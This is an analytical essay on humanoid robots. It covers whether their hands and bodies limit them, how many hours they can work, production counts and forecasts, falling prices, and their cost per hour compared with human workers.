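A better control policy makes a robot more useful only if the robot's body can do the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the research organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether the bodies of today's humanoids are good enough. Cotra thinks poor control holds them back more than poor bodies do, while Lee worries about hands, energy use and repairs. One way to test whether a robot's body can do a particular task is to have a person control the robot.

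### The teleoperation test

If a skilled person can do a task by teleoperating a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that task, and an autonomous policy that fails at it has a control problem. If the person fails too, the body may be inadequate, or the operator may be unable to see and feel enough through the controls.

*Introducing PhAIL* describes a benchmark in which an arm with a two-finger gripper moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A person working by hand moved 1,331 items an hour, and a person teleoperating the robot moved 330, about a quarter as many. The best of four policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, moved 64, about a fifth of the operator's rate. The operator also moved every item, while the policy had moved only about half when time ran out.

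*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a later paper on the same benchmark, counts failures as lost time and puts the best policies at about 77 seconds per item, compared with 10.5 seconds for the operators. All four policies had learned from about 13 hours of demonstrations with standard training settings, so better training might close some of the gap without changing the robot.

On an easy task, trained policies can do almost as well as teleoperation. *Teleopit* (2026) reports that a teleoperated humanoid put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 trials, and that two policies trained on the teleoperation recordings succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20.

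Results from a harder set of tasks show why a failed teleoperation test is weak evidence that the robot's hardware is at fault. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, had operators use a five-fingered robot hand for seven tasks, including hammering, turning a screwdriver and replacing a light bulb. When the hand simply copied the operator's finger movements, at most 6 percent of trials succeeded on average. The researchers then added a controller, trained in simulation, that took the operator's intended positions for the fingertips and the object and worked out the contacts itself. Success rose to 75 percent with the same hand. However, the controller needs a motion-capture system and separate training for each object.

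A robot's body can do more than a person achieves with it by teleoperation. In a user study in *SAPS* (2026), people who shared control of a real robot with a policy succeeded more often than either the policy alone or people using ordinary teleoperation.

Parts other than the hand may also limit a robot. When the builders of a robot called Pixel kept its head from moving, it still completed one of three tasks but averaged only 20 and 36 percent progress on the other two, according to *Pixel* (2026). They ran only five trials of each task.

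### Human and robot hands

Most commercial robot hands have about six independently driven joints, and only a few have more than twelve, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). The human hand has around 20, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) finds that leading robot designs are converging on a similar number, 20 to 22. The phone maker Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints gripped objects stably 15 to 38 percent more often than simpler ones. It found little benefit beyond 23.

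The table gives rough figures for people and a range of examples for robots.

| Property | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Independently driven joints | About 20 | 6 in most commercial hands, 20 to 22 in leading ones |
| Fingertip force | Often 50 newtons or more in a pinch | About 12 newtons for a cheap open-source hand, 34 for a hydraulic research hand |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 283 sensing points on one research hand |
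| Weight | About 400 grams | 320 grams to 1.4 kilograms |
| Price | None | A few hundred dollars to build, up to more than $100,000 to buy |
| Life | Decades, with healing | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, according to ratings |

Speed is probably not a basic obstacle for robot hands. A hand from DLR, the German aerospace centre, reached finger speeds of about 3,500 degrees a second by using elastic drives as well as motors. At that speed, a finger would bend 90 degrees in about a fortieth of a second.

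Most of the robot figures deserve some suspicion. Abuelsamen compared published specifications in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) and found that nobody outside the makers had measured any of the joint counts, forces, weights or prices. The specifications used "fingertip force" for six different measurements. Researchers also seldom use the newer hands. The older Allegro hand appeared in 35 of the 113 studies surveyed, while eight hands that anyone could buy or build appeared in none.

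### Brooks's argument about touch

Robot hands are furthest behind in touch, and Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies training humanoids on video will fail because of this. Speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots all learned from enormous numbers of examples, but Brooks says engineers had already worked out how to capture the right information in each case. For example, telephone engineers had studied which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable method for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. When Brooks wrote in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were both relying on video of people at work, which doesn't record what those people feel.

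Brooks's most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, though she can still see and can feel forces in the rest of her hand. Brooks also suspects that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a policy goes straight from what the robot senses now to its next movement.

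The match experiment shows that people depend on touch, but they have had a lifetime of practice with it. A robot that never had touch might learn to do the same task another way. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that no one without touch could reach into a bag, recognize several unseen objects and pull out the right one.

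Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, tested how much touch helps a teleoperator. Twelve people used a simple robot finger to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart, without looking. A small display under the operator's fingertip could reproduce the pattern of contact on the robot's finger. With this feedback, people overshot less and their movements were closer to those they made with a bare finger. A robot policy trained on recordings made with touch feedback succeeded in 92 percent of attempts, against 63 percent for one trained on recordings made without it. The human participants could not see the objects, however, so touch mattered more in their experiments than it would in many chores.

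### Doing without human hands

Cameras can partly replace touch. Benjie Holson, who designed the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that a camera on the robot's wrist can see the rubber fingertips and the object deform, which lets the policy infer the force. A robot spreading peanut butter can see the knife press into the bread. Brooks had cited Holson's challenges as examples of what robots couldn't do, and within months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15. Brooks told a reader that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, but Physical Intelligence used ordinary cameras. The result counts against him on these tasks, though the robots were far from reliable. Cameras can't see inside a pocket, but Holson considers touch sensors far worse, more expensive and more delicate.

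Many jobs don't need fingers. Brooks points out that grippers with two parallel fingers still dominate in industry, alongside suction cups, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for factory work. Companies have adapted to these tools, for example by developing soft shipping packages together with the suction cups that pick them up. Lee suggests that people could adapt on a larger scale by fitting machines with bigger knobs, which would make cheap, reliable robots with poor hands quite useful.

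Brooks replies that humanoid makers promise a robot that can take over a job without any such changes. This is a fair objection to the promise, but an employer willing to change the packaging doesn't need such a robot. Rivière and Denain think adaptation works in some warehouses and factories but not on building sites, which change constantly. Homes have the same problem. A shortage of good hands should therefore delay plumbing and home care much more than warehouse work.

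### Falling robots and safety rules

Brooks also considers full-size walking robots dangerous. They keep their balance by moving stiff legs with powerful motors, and if one falls, a fast-moving metal limb can injure anyone nearby. Small humanoids that seem harmless are a poor guide to the risk, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass. Brooks reckons it needs at least eight times the energy to stay upright. If it topples, it releases sixteen times as much energy as the smaller robot would, because it also has twice as far to fall. He advises people to stay three metres away from full-size walking robots.

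Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, but it makes a balancing robot fall over. Holson therefore prefers arms and a head on a wheeled base. This solves much of the problem in buildings with lifts and level floors, but it rules out stairs and rough ground.

Safety standards for industrial robots did not yet properly cover humanoids in 2025. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from the company that makes the humanoid Digit, said that work to extend them was under way. Until the standards are extended, companies can use a workcell, an area that physically separates the robot from people. This works for moving boxes but not for tasks that require contact with people, such as helping a patient out of bed. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for making a robot safe enough to leave its workcell in industrial settings, but Brooks doubted that estimate.

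### How many hours a robot works

A robot can work day and night, except when it stops for charging, repairs or help from people. For illustration, suppose it runs for three hours on a charge and takes one hour to recharge. Suppose also that it breaks down once every 100 running hours on average, that each repair takes 12 hours, and that it spends five minutes of each running hour waiting for someone to fix a problem.

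Charging alone reduces 24 hours to 18. In the time between two breakdowns, the robot runs for 100 hours, charges for 33 and spends 12 under repair, so it runs for 69 percent of the time, or 16.5 hours a day. Waiting for help reduces this to 15.1 productive hours. As a formula, the daily total is

24 × (1 − w) × T / (T(1 + c/b) + R),

where w is the share of running time lost to waiting, T the running hours between breakdowns, b the hours per charge, c the hours of charging and R the hours per repair. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

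| Case | Productive hours a day |
|---|---|
| Assumptions as above | 15.1 |
| Someone swaps the battery in three minutes instead of charging it | 19.4 |
| Breakdowns are ten times rarer | 16.4 |
| Each repair takes a week | 7.3 |

Battery life matters, but a company can work around it with spare batteries. Slow repairs are a bigger problem, so a robot that a local technician can fix overnight may be worth far more than a slightly better one that has to go back to the factory. Slow movements also reduce the robot's output, which affects its hourly cost.

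The number of interruptions can matter more than the time they take. PhAIL's best policy needed help about every four minutes. If each interruption took one minute, the robot in the example would still work for about 13 hours a day, but somebody would have to stay beside it throughout. Better control could therefore save more labour than a better battery.

### Worn-out hands

Pei compares hands rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles with a workload of 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. At that pace a hand would reach the end of its rated life in one to two months. Some hands fail much sooner under heavy loads, after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. In Figure's trial at a BMW factory, the forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot.

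Touch sensors may wear out even faster. Abuelsamen describes an endurance test in which a hand's artificial skin began to deteriorate after 2,000 to 4,000 grasps and sensor wires snapped after 4,500 to 7,000. At Pei's workload, both would happen on the first day. One test can't represent every design, but it suggests that solving Brooks's problem would require sensors that are more sensitive and much tougher.

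Some designers try to make repairs easier instead. The joints of a research hand called ORCA pop out before they break, and owners of the Aero Hand Open can 3D-print replacement parts. But a new part may behave slightly differently from the old one, and some policies are sensitive to such differences. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports that a policy for inserting a pipe succeeded in 93 percent of trials on one robot arm but in only one of ten on a second arm of the same model. Policies trained on many kinds of robot may work better on unfamiliar hardware. One such policy, π0.7, folded a T-shirt on a machine that was new to it.

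### Which limits are falling

The price of a hand with many joints has fallen quickly. The Shadow Hand, a long-established research model, costs more than $100,000 and is hard to repair, according to *Ruka-v2* (2026). *DexLink Hand* (2026) lists a later commercial hand with 19 joints at $16,000, and Pei lists one with 22 driven joints at about $6,500. A six-joint hand costs about $930. These hands differ in strength and sensing, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but buyers can now get many more joints for their money.

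Durability seems to be improving too, though the evidence is weaker. In *ORCA* (2025), a hand grasped a soft toy 2,250 times in two and a half hours without a fault before its makers ended the test. The hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026) opened and closed more than 400,000 times over more than 90 hours without breaking a cable, but this did not test months of gripping heavy or awkward objects.

Brooks expects slower progress in machines that do heavy work. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that engineers can't keep shrinking such machines as they did computer chips, because the loads stay the same size. He thinks today's machines may be about four times larger than necessary, which would allow at most a fourfold cut in price. The fall in hand prices shows that new designs and suppliers can sometimes cut the price of a single part by more than that. But it doesn't resolve the problem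 of heavy loads, since the Aero Hand's fingertip force of 12 newtons can hold up only a little over a kilogram.

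## How fast robots can be manufactured

Even robots with good hardware and control policies will do little of the world's physical work until factories can build them in large numbers. Humanoids are the easiest general-purpose robots to track because several research firms count them. These counts exclude robot arms on carts and other designs that might do the same jobs.

Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly, but from a low base. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, 2026, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*).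 By comparison, China built 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies the country.

### Why the counts disagree

The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids in 2025, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance counted about 20,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to CNMRA. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the alliance counted over 30,000 in the first half of 2026, more than 1.5 times Smart Analytics Global's worldwide count.

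*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), which reports IDC's figures, give totals in between. Both also give separate figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree.

| Counter, first half of 2026 | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
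| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |

IDC has the highest total in the table but the lowest figure for Unitree. That leaves about 11,000 robots from all other makers, compared with about 5,000 in each of the other two counts. IDC may be counting more small companies or more kinds of machine.

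The industry has no agreed definition of a humanoid, or of when a company has "produced" one. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, but Caixin Global's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026) reports that the company disputed this, saying it had delivered more than 5,500 and built more than 6,500. Counts can also include smaller robots. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size.

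AgiBot says it had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The analysts' shipment figures for AgiBot give a similar total, about 19,500 from the start of 2025 to the end of that month. But this is not independent confirmation, because many such estimates rely on what the companies report, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

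### What buyers do with them

Most humanoids do not yet replace anyone's physical labour. Counterpoint found that in the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research or recording training data. About 19 percent served customers, for example as guides, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. IDC similarly found that 69 percent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier.

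Smart Analytics Global, however, classed more than 70 percent of shipments as "industrial and commercial". The figures may be compatible, because a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre is in commercial use. Shops, theme parks and public places also accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that one Chinese theme park has more than 300 AgiBot robots, which perform and lead educational tours.

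Counterpoint's percentages imply that factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, some of them for trials. The founder of UBTECH, a Chinese company that specializes in factory humanoids, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If that holds for all 4,000, they do the work of about 2,000 people working the same hours.

Makers seldom publish how many hours their robots work, but Figure did for its trial at BMW. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) puts the total at just over 1,250 hours in eleven months. A full-time American employee would work that many hours in about eight months.

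### Chinese output and American targets

Chinese companies made 95 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count, and 97 percent by Smart Analytics Global's. Most of the buyers are Chinese too. IDC puts their share at about 78 percent, and Smart Analytics Global estimates it at more than 85 percent (Chi and Zhang, 2026, *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments*).

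AgiBot took about three years from its founding to build its first 10,000 robots, and about six months to build the next 10,000. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTECH shipped about 3,200 humanoids of all kinds in the third quarter. In September UBTECH opened a factory that it says can make more than 10,000 a year, or one every ten minutes (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026). At that pace, a single eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would produce 12,000. But the only evidence for that pace so far is a simulation and the factory's recent start-up, and it isn't clear that customers will order that many.

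Tesla has far larger plans for its Optimus humanoid, but a much worse record. It designed its new production line in Fremont, California, to make a million robots a year, and eventually wants to make ten million a year in Texas. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that thousands would be working in the company's factories by the end of 2025. By July 2026, Tesla had not reported making any robots on the new line. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla announced the start of production in October without saying how many robots it had made.

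Musk said reaching 20,000 Optimus robots a week, or about a million a year, would take at least another year. He also moved the first customer deliveries to late 2027, citing the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). For comparison, Tesla took about a year from the start of Model 3 production in 2017 to reach 5,000 cars a week, roughly twice as long as planned. Cars already had an established parts industry, whereas Musk says almost everything in Optimus is new and has no existing supply chain.

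### Motors, gears and other parts

The supply of parts will probably limit production more than final assembly. Tesla announced early in 2026 that it would convert part of its Fremont car factory, and it was building robots there by October. But its Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk says that output will depend on whichever part is in shortest supply.

The joints are the largest expense. Each contains a motor and usually a gear that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Interesting Engineering puts the joints at 40 to 60 percent of a humanoid's parts cost. A typical robot uses 20 to 40 harmonic gears, which are compact and very precise, and a similar number of simpler planetary gears. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has more than 80 percent of the world market for harmonic gears. Leaderdrive, a Chinese competitor, has about 10 percent and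 is investing in capacity to make another million gears a year.

Those extra million gears would be enough for only 25,000 to 50,000 robots. Building a million robots a year would take 20 to 40 expansions of that size, unless designers found ways to use fewer harmonic gears per robot. Some robots also need roller screws, which convert rotation into a straight push and require precisely ground threads. New plants for parts like these usually take a few years to build and bring up to full quality, partly because they need specialized machine tools.

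Strong, compact motors use rare-earth magnets. China does about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of its magnet processing. At present production volumes, humanoids need far fewer magnets than electric cars do, so political disruption of the supply is a more immediate risk than demand from robot makers. New magnet plants outside China could reduce that risk within a few years, but opening a new mine can take more than a decade.

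From December 29, 2026, China will also require export licences for some legged robots, strong joints made for them and a wide range of software, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026). Two-legged robots are mostly exempt, but the rules on software and know-how apply to every type of legged robot and cover simulators, training systems and hand designs. The Chinese government cites military uses and says it will approve applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The rules may therefore slow foreign makers that rely on Chinese engineering more than they slow foreign buyers of finished humanoids.

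Making robot hands may take more factory capacity than making the robots themselves. Tesla's managers call hands the hardest hardware to get right, partly because they need custom gears. If hands last only one to two months, as they would at Pei's workload, each hand in use would need replacing at least six times a year. A fleet of a million robots would then need at least six million new hands a year, even if each robot wore out only one of its hands. Simple grippers or more durable hands would avoid most of this demand.

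Batteries should be a much smaller problem. A humanoid's battery stores roughly 2 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 60 for an electric car, so a million humanoids would need about as much battery capacity as 33,000 cars, which is fewer than Tesla delivers in an average week. Robots also need powerful chips, and new chip plants take years to build, but a million robots a year is few compared with the 284 million smartphones shipped in China in 2025, according to Caixin Global.

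### Forecasts and how they have fared

The table lists several forecasts and the average yearly growth in output each would require if makers shipped 60,000 humanoids in 2026. Interesting Engineering reports the Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley forecasts. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives the firm's April forecast, and Koetsier reports the later revision.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Growth needed from 60,000 in 2026 |
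|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | 1.4 million a year by 2035 | 42% |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 13 million in service by 2035 | About 64% |
| Omdia, January 2026 | 2.6 million a year by 2035 | 52% |
| IDC, April 2026 | Over 510,000 a year by 2030 | 71% |
| Smart Analytics Global, August 2026 | 500,000 a year by 2030 | 70% |
| IDC, September 2026 | Over 750,000 a year by 2030 | 88% |

*Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) reports that Omdia expects shipments of advanced robots to pass a million a year by the early 2030s. Morgan Stanley forecasts a billion humanoids in 2050 and a market worth $5 trillion. For the same year, Citigroup forecasts a market of $7 trillion and RBC one of $9 trillion. These market values aren't directly comparable, because Morgan Stanley's, for one, includes services and supply chains as well as robots.

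These forecasters all have a financial reason to make the market look large. Research firms sell reports to the industry, and banks earn money when investors trade or buy into robot companies. But their recent short-term forecasts have mostly been too low. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in Chinese shipments in 2026 from 94 percent in the spring to 107 percent in its July *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, worldwide shipments in the first nine months were already 138 percent above its estimate for the whole of 2025. Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 robots in China in 2026, but IDC counted more than 19,000 there in the first half of the year.

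Counterpoint's January forecast was roughly right about the number of robots but has so far been wrong about their use. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the firm expected total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, with 72 percent of that year's robots going to logistics, manufacturing and car making. The total is on course to pass 100,000 in 2027, but factories and logistics together received only 18 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to match the forecast. Forecasters have underestimated how many humanoids people would buy for shows, research and data collection, but that demand is weak evidence of how soon factories will want millions.

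### The experience curve

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. The experience curve describes the tendency of unit cost to fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(x) = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here C₀ is the cost when makers have built x₀ units in total, C(x) is the cost when they have built x, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of total units built multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.234, the cost falls by 15 percent.

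Based on IDC's figures, the average price of a humanoid fell by roughly 8 percent for each doubling of cumulative shipments. The price dropped from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, while cumulative shipments grew about sixfold, or by 2.6 doublings. This estimate may be misleading because prices also depend on profit margins and on the mix of large and small robots.

The next table starts from a price of $30,000 per robot at a cumulative total of 80,000 robots, roughly the number that makers will have shipped by the end of 2026. It uses price as a stand-in for cost.

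| Fall per doubling | Unit cost after 1 million robots | Unit cost after 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $22,100 | $12,700 |
| 15% | $16,600 | $5,600 |
| 20% | $13,300 | $3,000 |

A 20 percent fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is about what solar panels achieved, and they are much simpler than robots. The curve is also a pattern from past products and may not hold for robots. Costs can't fall below the price of the materials, and they may jump if a better robot needs more expensive hands.

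### From 60,000 a year to 100 million robots

Suppose makers build 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and then multiply their output by g every year. After n years, counting 2026 as the first, they will have built 60,000 × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1). The table shows when the total would pass three milestones.

| Yearly growth in output | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | Output in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
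| 100% (doubling) | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 61 million |
| 70% | 2030 | 2034 | 2039 | 59 million |
| 50% | 2031 | 2036 | 2042 | 39 million |

With 70 percent growth, the total reaches 85 million at the end of 2038 and passes 100 million during 2039. The growth rate makes little difference to when the total reaches one million, but it changes when the total reaches 100 million by six years. If each robot did one person's job, 100 million robots would do the work of only about 3 percent of the world's workers.

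Growth of 70 or 100 percent a year for a decade or more would be unusual for a complicated product. Worldwide electric car sales grew from about 130,000 in 2012 to about 17 million in 2024, or roughly 50 percent a year. Ford's Model T output grew about 45 percent a year from 1909 to 1923. iPhone sales grew about 80 percent a year from 2008 to 2012, but a phone is small and Apple could draw on a large electronics industry. If humanoid output grew as fast as electric car sales did, the hundred-millionth humanoid would be built in about 2042. Faster growth is possible, especially if AI makes robots much more useful, but reaching 100 million by 2036 would require output to double every year for ten years.

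The projection assumes that no robot wears out, which matters little while growth is fast because most robots are new. If each robot lasted five years, about 97 percent of all those ever built would still be working if the total doubled every year, and 87 percent with 50 percent annual growth. If each lasted only two years, the shares would be 75 and 56 percent.

Materials and parts are a more serious omission. Making 60 million robots a year with current designs would take 1.2 to 2.4 billion harmonic gears. It would also mean making more robots a year than China makes vehicles, which Caixin Global puts at more than 34.5 million in 2025.

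The projection also assumes that there will be buyers for all the robots. Some experts told Chan that demand already lags behind the capacity to build humanoids, and in 2025 the Chinese government warned of a possible bubble. Monthly investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to a Caixin report that Modern Robotics & A.I. cites. Theme parks and laboratories can buy tens of thousands of robots a year but not tens of millions. Most buyers would have to be employers and households that wanted robots for ordinary work long before output reached tens of millions.

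## When a robot costs less than a worker

A robot that costs $10 an hour is more expensive than a worker who costs $25 an hour if the robot takes three times as long to do the same work. The usual measure for comparing them is therefore the cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what it costs for a robot to do what a person does in one hour.

### Working out the cost

To estimate this, spread the purchase price over the robot's life and add a year's maintenance, energy, computing and supervision. Then divide by the hours the robot works in a year times its speed relative to a person. A full estimate also includes integration, meaning the cost of installing the robot and adapting the workplace to it, and the cost of its failures:

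cost = ((P + I)/L + M)/(H × s) + W/(n × s) + F

Here P is the robot's price, I the integration cost, L its life in years and M the yearly cost of maintenance, energy and computing. H is the number of hours it works per year, s its speed relative to a person, W a supervisor's hourly cost and n the number of robots per supervisor. F is the cost of failures per human-equivalent hour of work.

Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years and needs $4,500 a year in upkeep. It works 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, and a supervisor who costs $25 an hour looks after ten robots. Leaving out the costs of integration and failures, the robot costs $2.90 an hour and its share of the supervisor costs $2.50, for a total of $5.40. If it works at a quarter of human speed, as Figure's humanoid did when sorting packages, the work a human does in an hour costs $21.60.

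The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $21.60 |
| The robot is free | $13.60 |
| It works at half of human speed | $10.80 |
| It works only 2,000 hours a year | $39.00 |
| It lasts 18 months | $29.60 |
| One supervisor looks after 20 robots | $16.60 |
| Every robot has its own supervisor | $111.60 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves more money than getting the robot for free, because a faster robot needs fewer hours of both machine time and supervision for the same work. But supervision can raise the cost most. Someone who watches fewer than four robots that work at a quarter of human speed would get more done by hand. In this example, one supervisor must cover at least eight robots for them to compete with a $25 worker. PhAIL's best policy needed help about every four minutes, so a supervisor with eight such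 robots would get a call about every 30 seconds.

Other costs can wipe out a small saving. Spending $25,000 on integration would add $6.67 per human-equivalent hour over three years, making the robot more expensive than the worker. Failures would add another $5 per hour if a person handles 100 items an hour, the robot spoils 1 percent of them and each mistake costs $5 to fix.

Computing could also cost far more than the example allows if a general AI model controls the robot. The cheapest model that Leet and colleagues tested would cost about $5.70 an hour to run at the pace it worked in their tests, which is more than the example robot's total hourly cost. However, the price of such models is falling quickly.

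### The six-week payback

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a much more optimistic calculation. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks. This assumes that the robot works at human speed all day and night, with no upkeep, supervision or integration costs.

The next table replaces those assumptions one after another with the ones in the worked example, keeping the value of human labor at $30 an hour.

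| Assumption, added to those above it | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| Human speed around the clock, with no other costs | 6 weeks |
| 5,000 hours a year | 10 weeks |
| Upkeep, and one supervisor for ten robots | 12 weeks |
| A quarter of human speed | 76 weeks |
| $25,000 for integration | 140 weeks |

Running costs and shorter hours only double the payback time. Low speed makes it more than six times longer, because the owner still pays for upkeep and supervision while the robot gets less done. Once the cost of integration is included, the robot pays for itself only about four months before it wears out. If each robot needs its own supervisor, it never pays for itself.

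Binder describes a future with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such AI could also operate machinery competently, which is a reason to leave out human supervisors. If it also let robots work at human speed, even a more expensive robot would pay for itself quickly. A $60,000 robot with $4,500 of yearly upkeep would do so in about five months if it worked 5,000 hours a year.

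But AI that could do everything a person can do on a computer might still be slow at controlling a robot. Apple's AMP1 robot spent about three quarters of its time waiting for the model to reason. The calculation also keeps the value of labor at $30 an hour. If robots became plentiful, competition would probably push down the price of the work they do, so later buyers would save less than early ones.

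### Prices and rentals in 2026

Some robots already sell for less than the $30,000 in these examples, but the cheapest don't have the best record of paid work. The first five prices in the table come from Binder and from Rivière and Denain, and the last comes from Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*.

| Robot | Price |
|---|---|
| Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid | About $13,500 |
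| 1X Neo, a household humanoid | $20,000, or $500 a month |
| Galaxea R1 Lite, shown making beds | $40,000 |
| Figure's humanoid | $130,000 |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch, a box unloader | An estimated $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Agility Digit v5, a warehouse humanoid | About $200,000, or $8,500 a month |

The most detailed public accounts come from Agility, an American company that had to publish its finances before joining the stock market in November 2026. Its Digit robots mostly move totes, the plastic crates that warehouses use. A customer who rents the new model pays a deployment fee of about $25,000 on top of the rent. A customer who buys it pays about $400,000 in total over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, including $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

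These are planned prices, but some evidence suggests customers will pay them. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, found one actual sale in the filing, of five robots at $210,000 each, though the buyer was also an Agility investor. Another customer has ordered 1,000 robots for three years at roughly $100,000 a year each. According to GeekWire, that order depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares, which lowers the real price.

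The hourly cost of a Digit depends heavily on the customer's schedule. The table spreads the deployment fee over five years and assumes the robot works as fast as a person.

| Hours worked per week | Cost per hour, rented | Cost per hour, bought |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (one shift) | $51 | $38 |
| 68 | $30 | $23 |
| 120 (two ten-hour shifts, six days) | $17 | $13 |

Rojas (2026) points out in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that Agility compares its Digit robot with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, so a rented robot breaks even at about 68 hours a week. Sankar uses official wage figures to estimate a warehouse worker's full cost at $24 to $28 an hour, which raises the break-even point to about 76 hours a week.

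Neither comparison accounts for the robot working more slowly than a person, and Agility has not published how many totes Digit moves per hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that holds for Digit, a rented robot costs $34 per human-equivalent hour even on two long shifts, slightly more than Agility's worker, and a purchased one costs $26.

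The closest thing to a reported cost per task comes from a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Digit robots there moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months, or 196 a day, according to 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026). At the new model's rental price, a single robot with that output would cost about $1.50 per tote. A worker at Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour would match that by moving 20 totes an hour, and a skilled worker can move dozens. The daily average includes quiet days and the early months, so it probably understates how fast Digit can work. But if the site used more than one robot at a time, the cost per tote would be higher.

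Agility could charge less. Sankar calculates that the company spends $240,000 over five years to build, install and service a rented Digit, while the customer pays $535,000. The difference has to cover research and other expenses, and Agility lost $140 million on its operations in 2025. The company hopes to cut the cost of parts from $150,000 to $30,000 per robot once it makes 10,000 a year. The direct cost would then be about $4 an hour on the two-shift schedule, so a rival willing to accept a thin margin could undercut most warehouse wages if its robots were fast enough.

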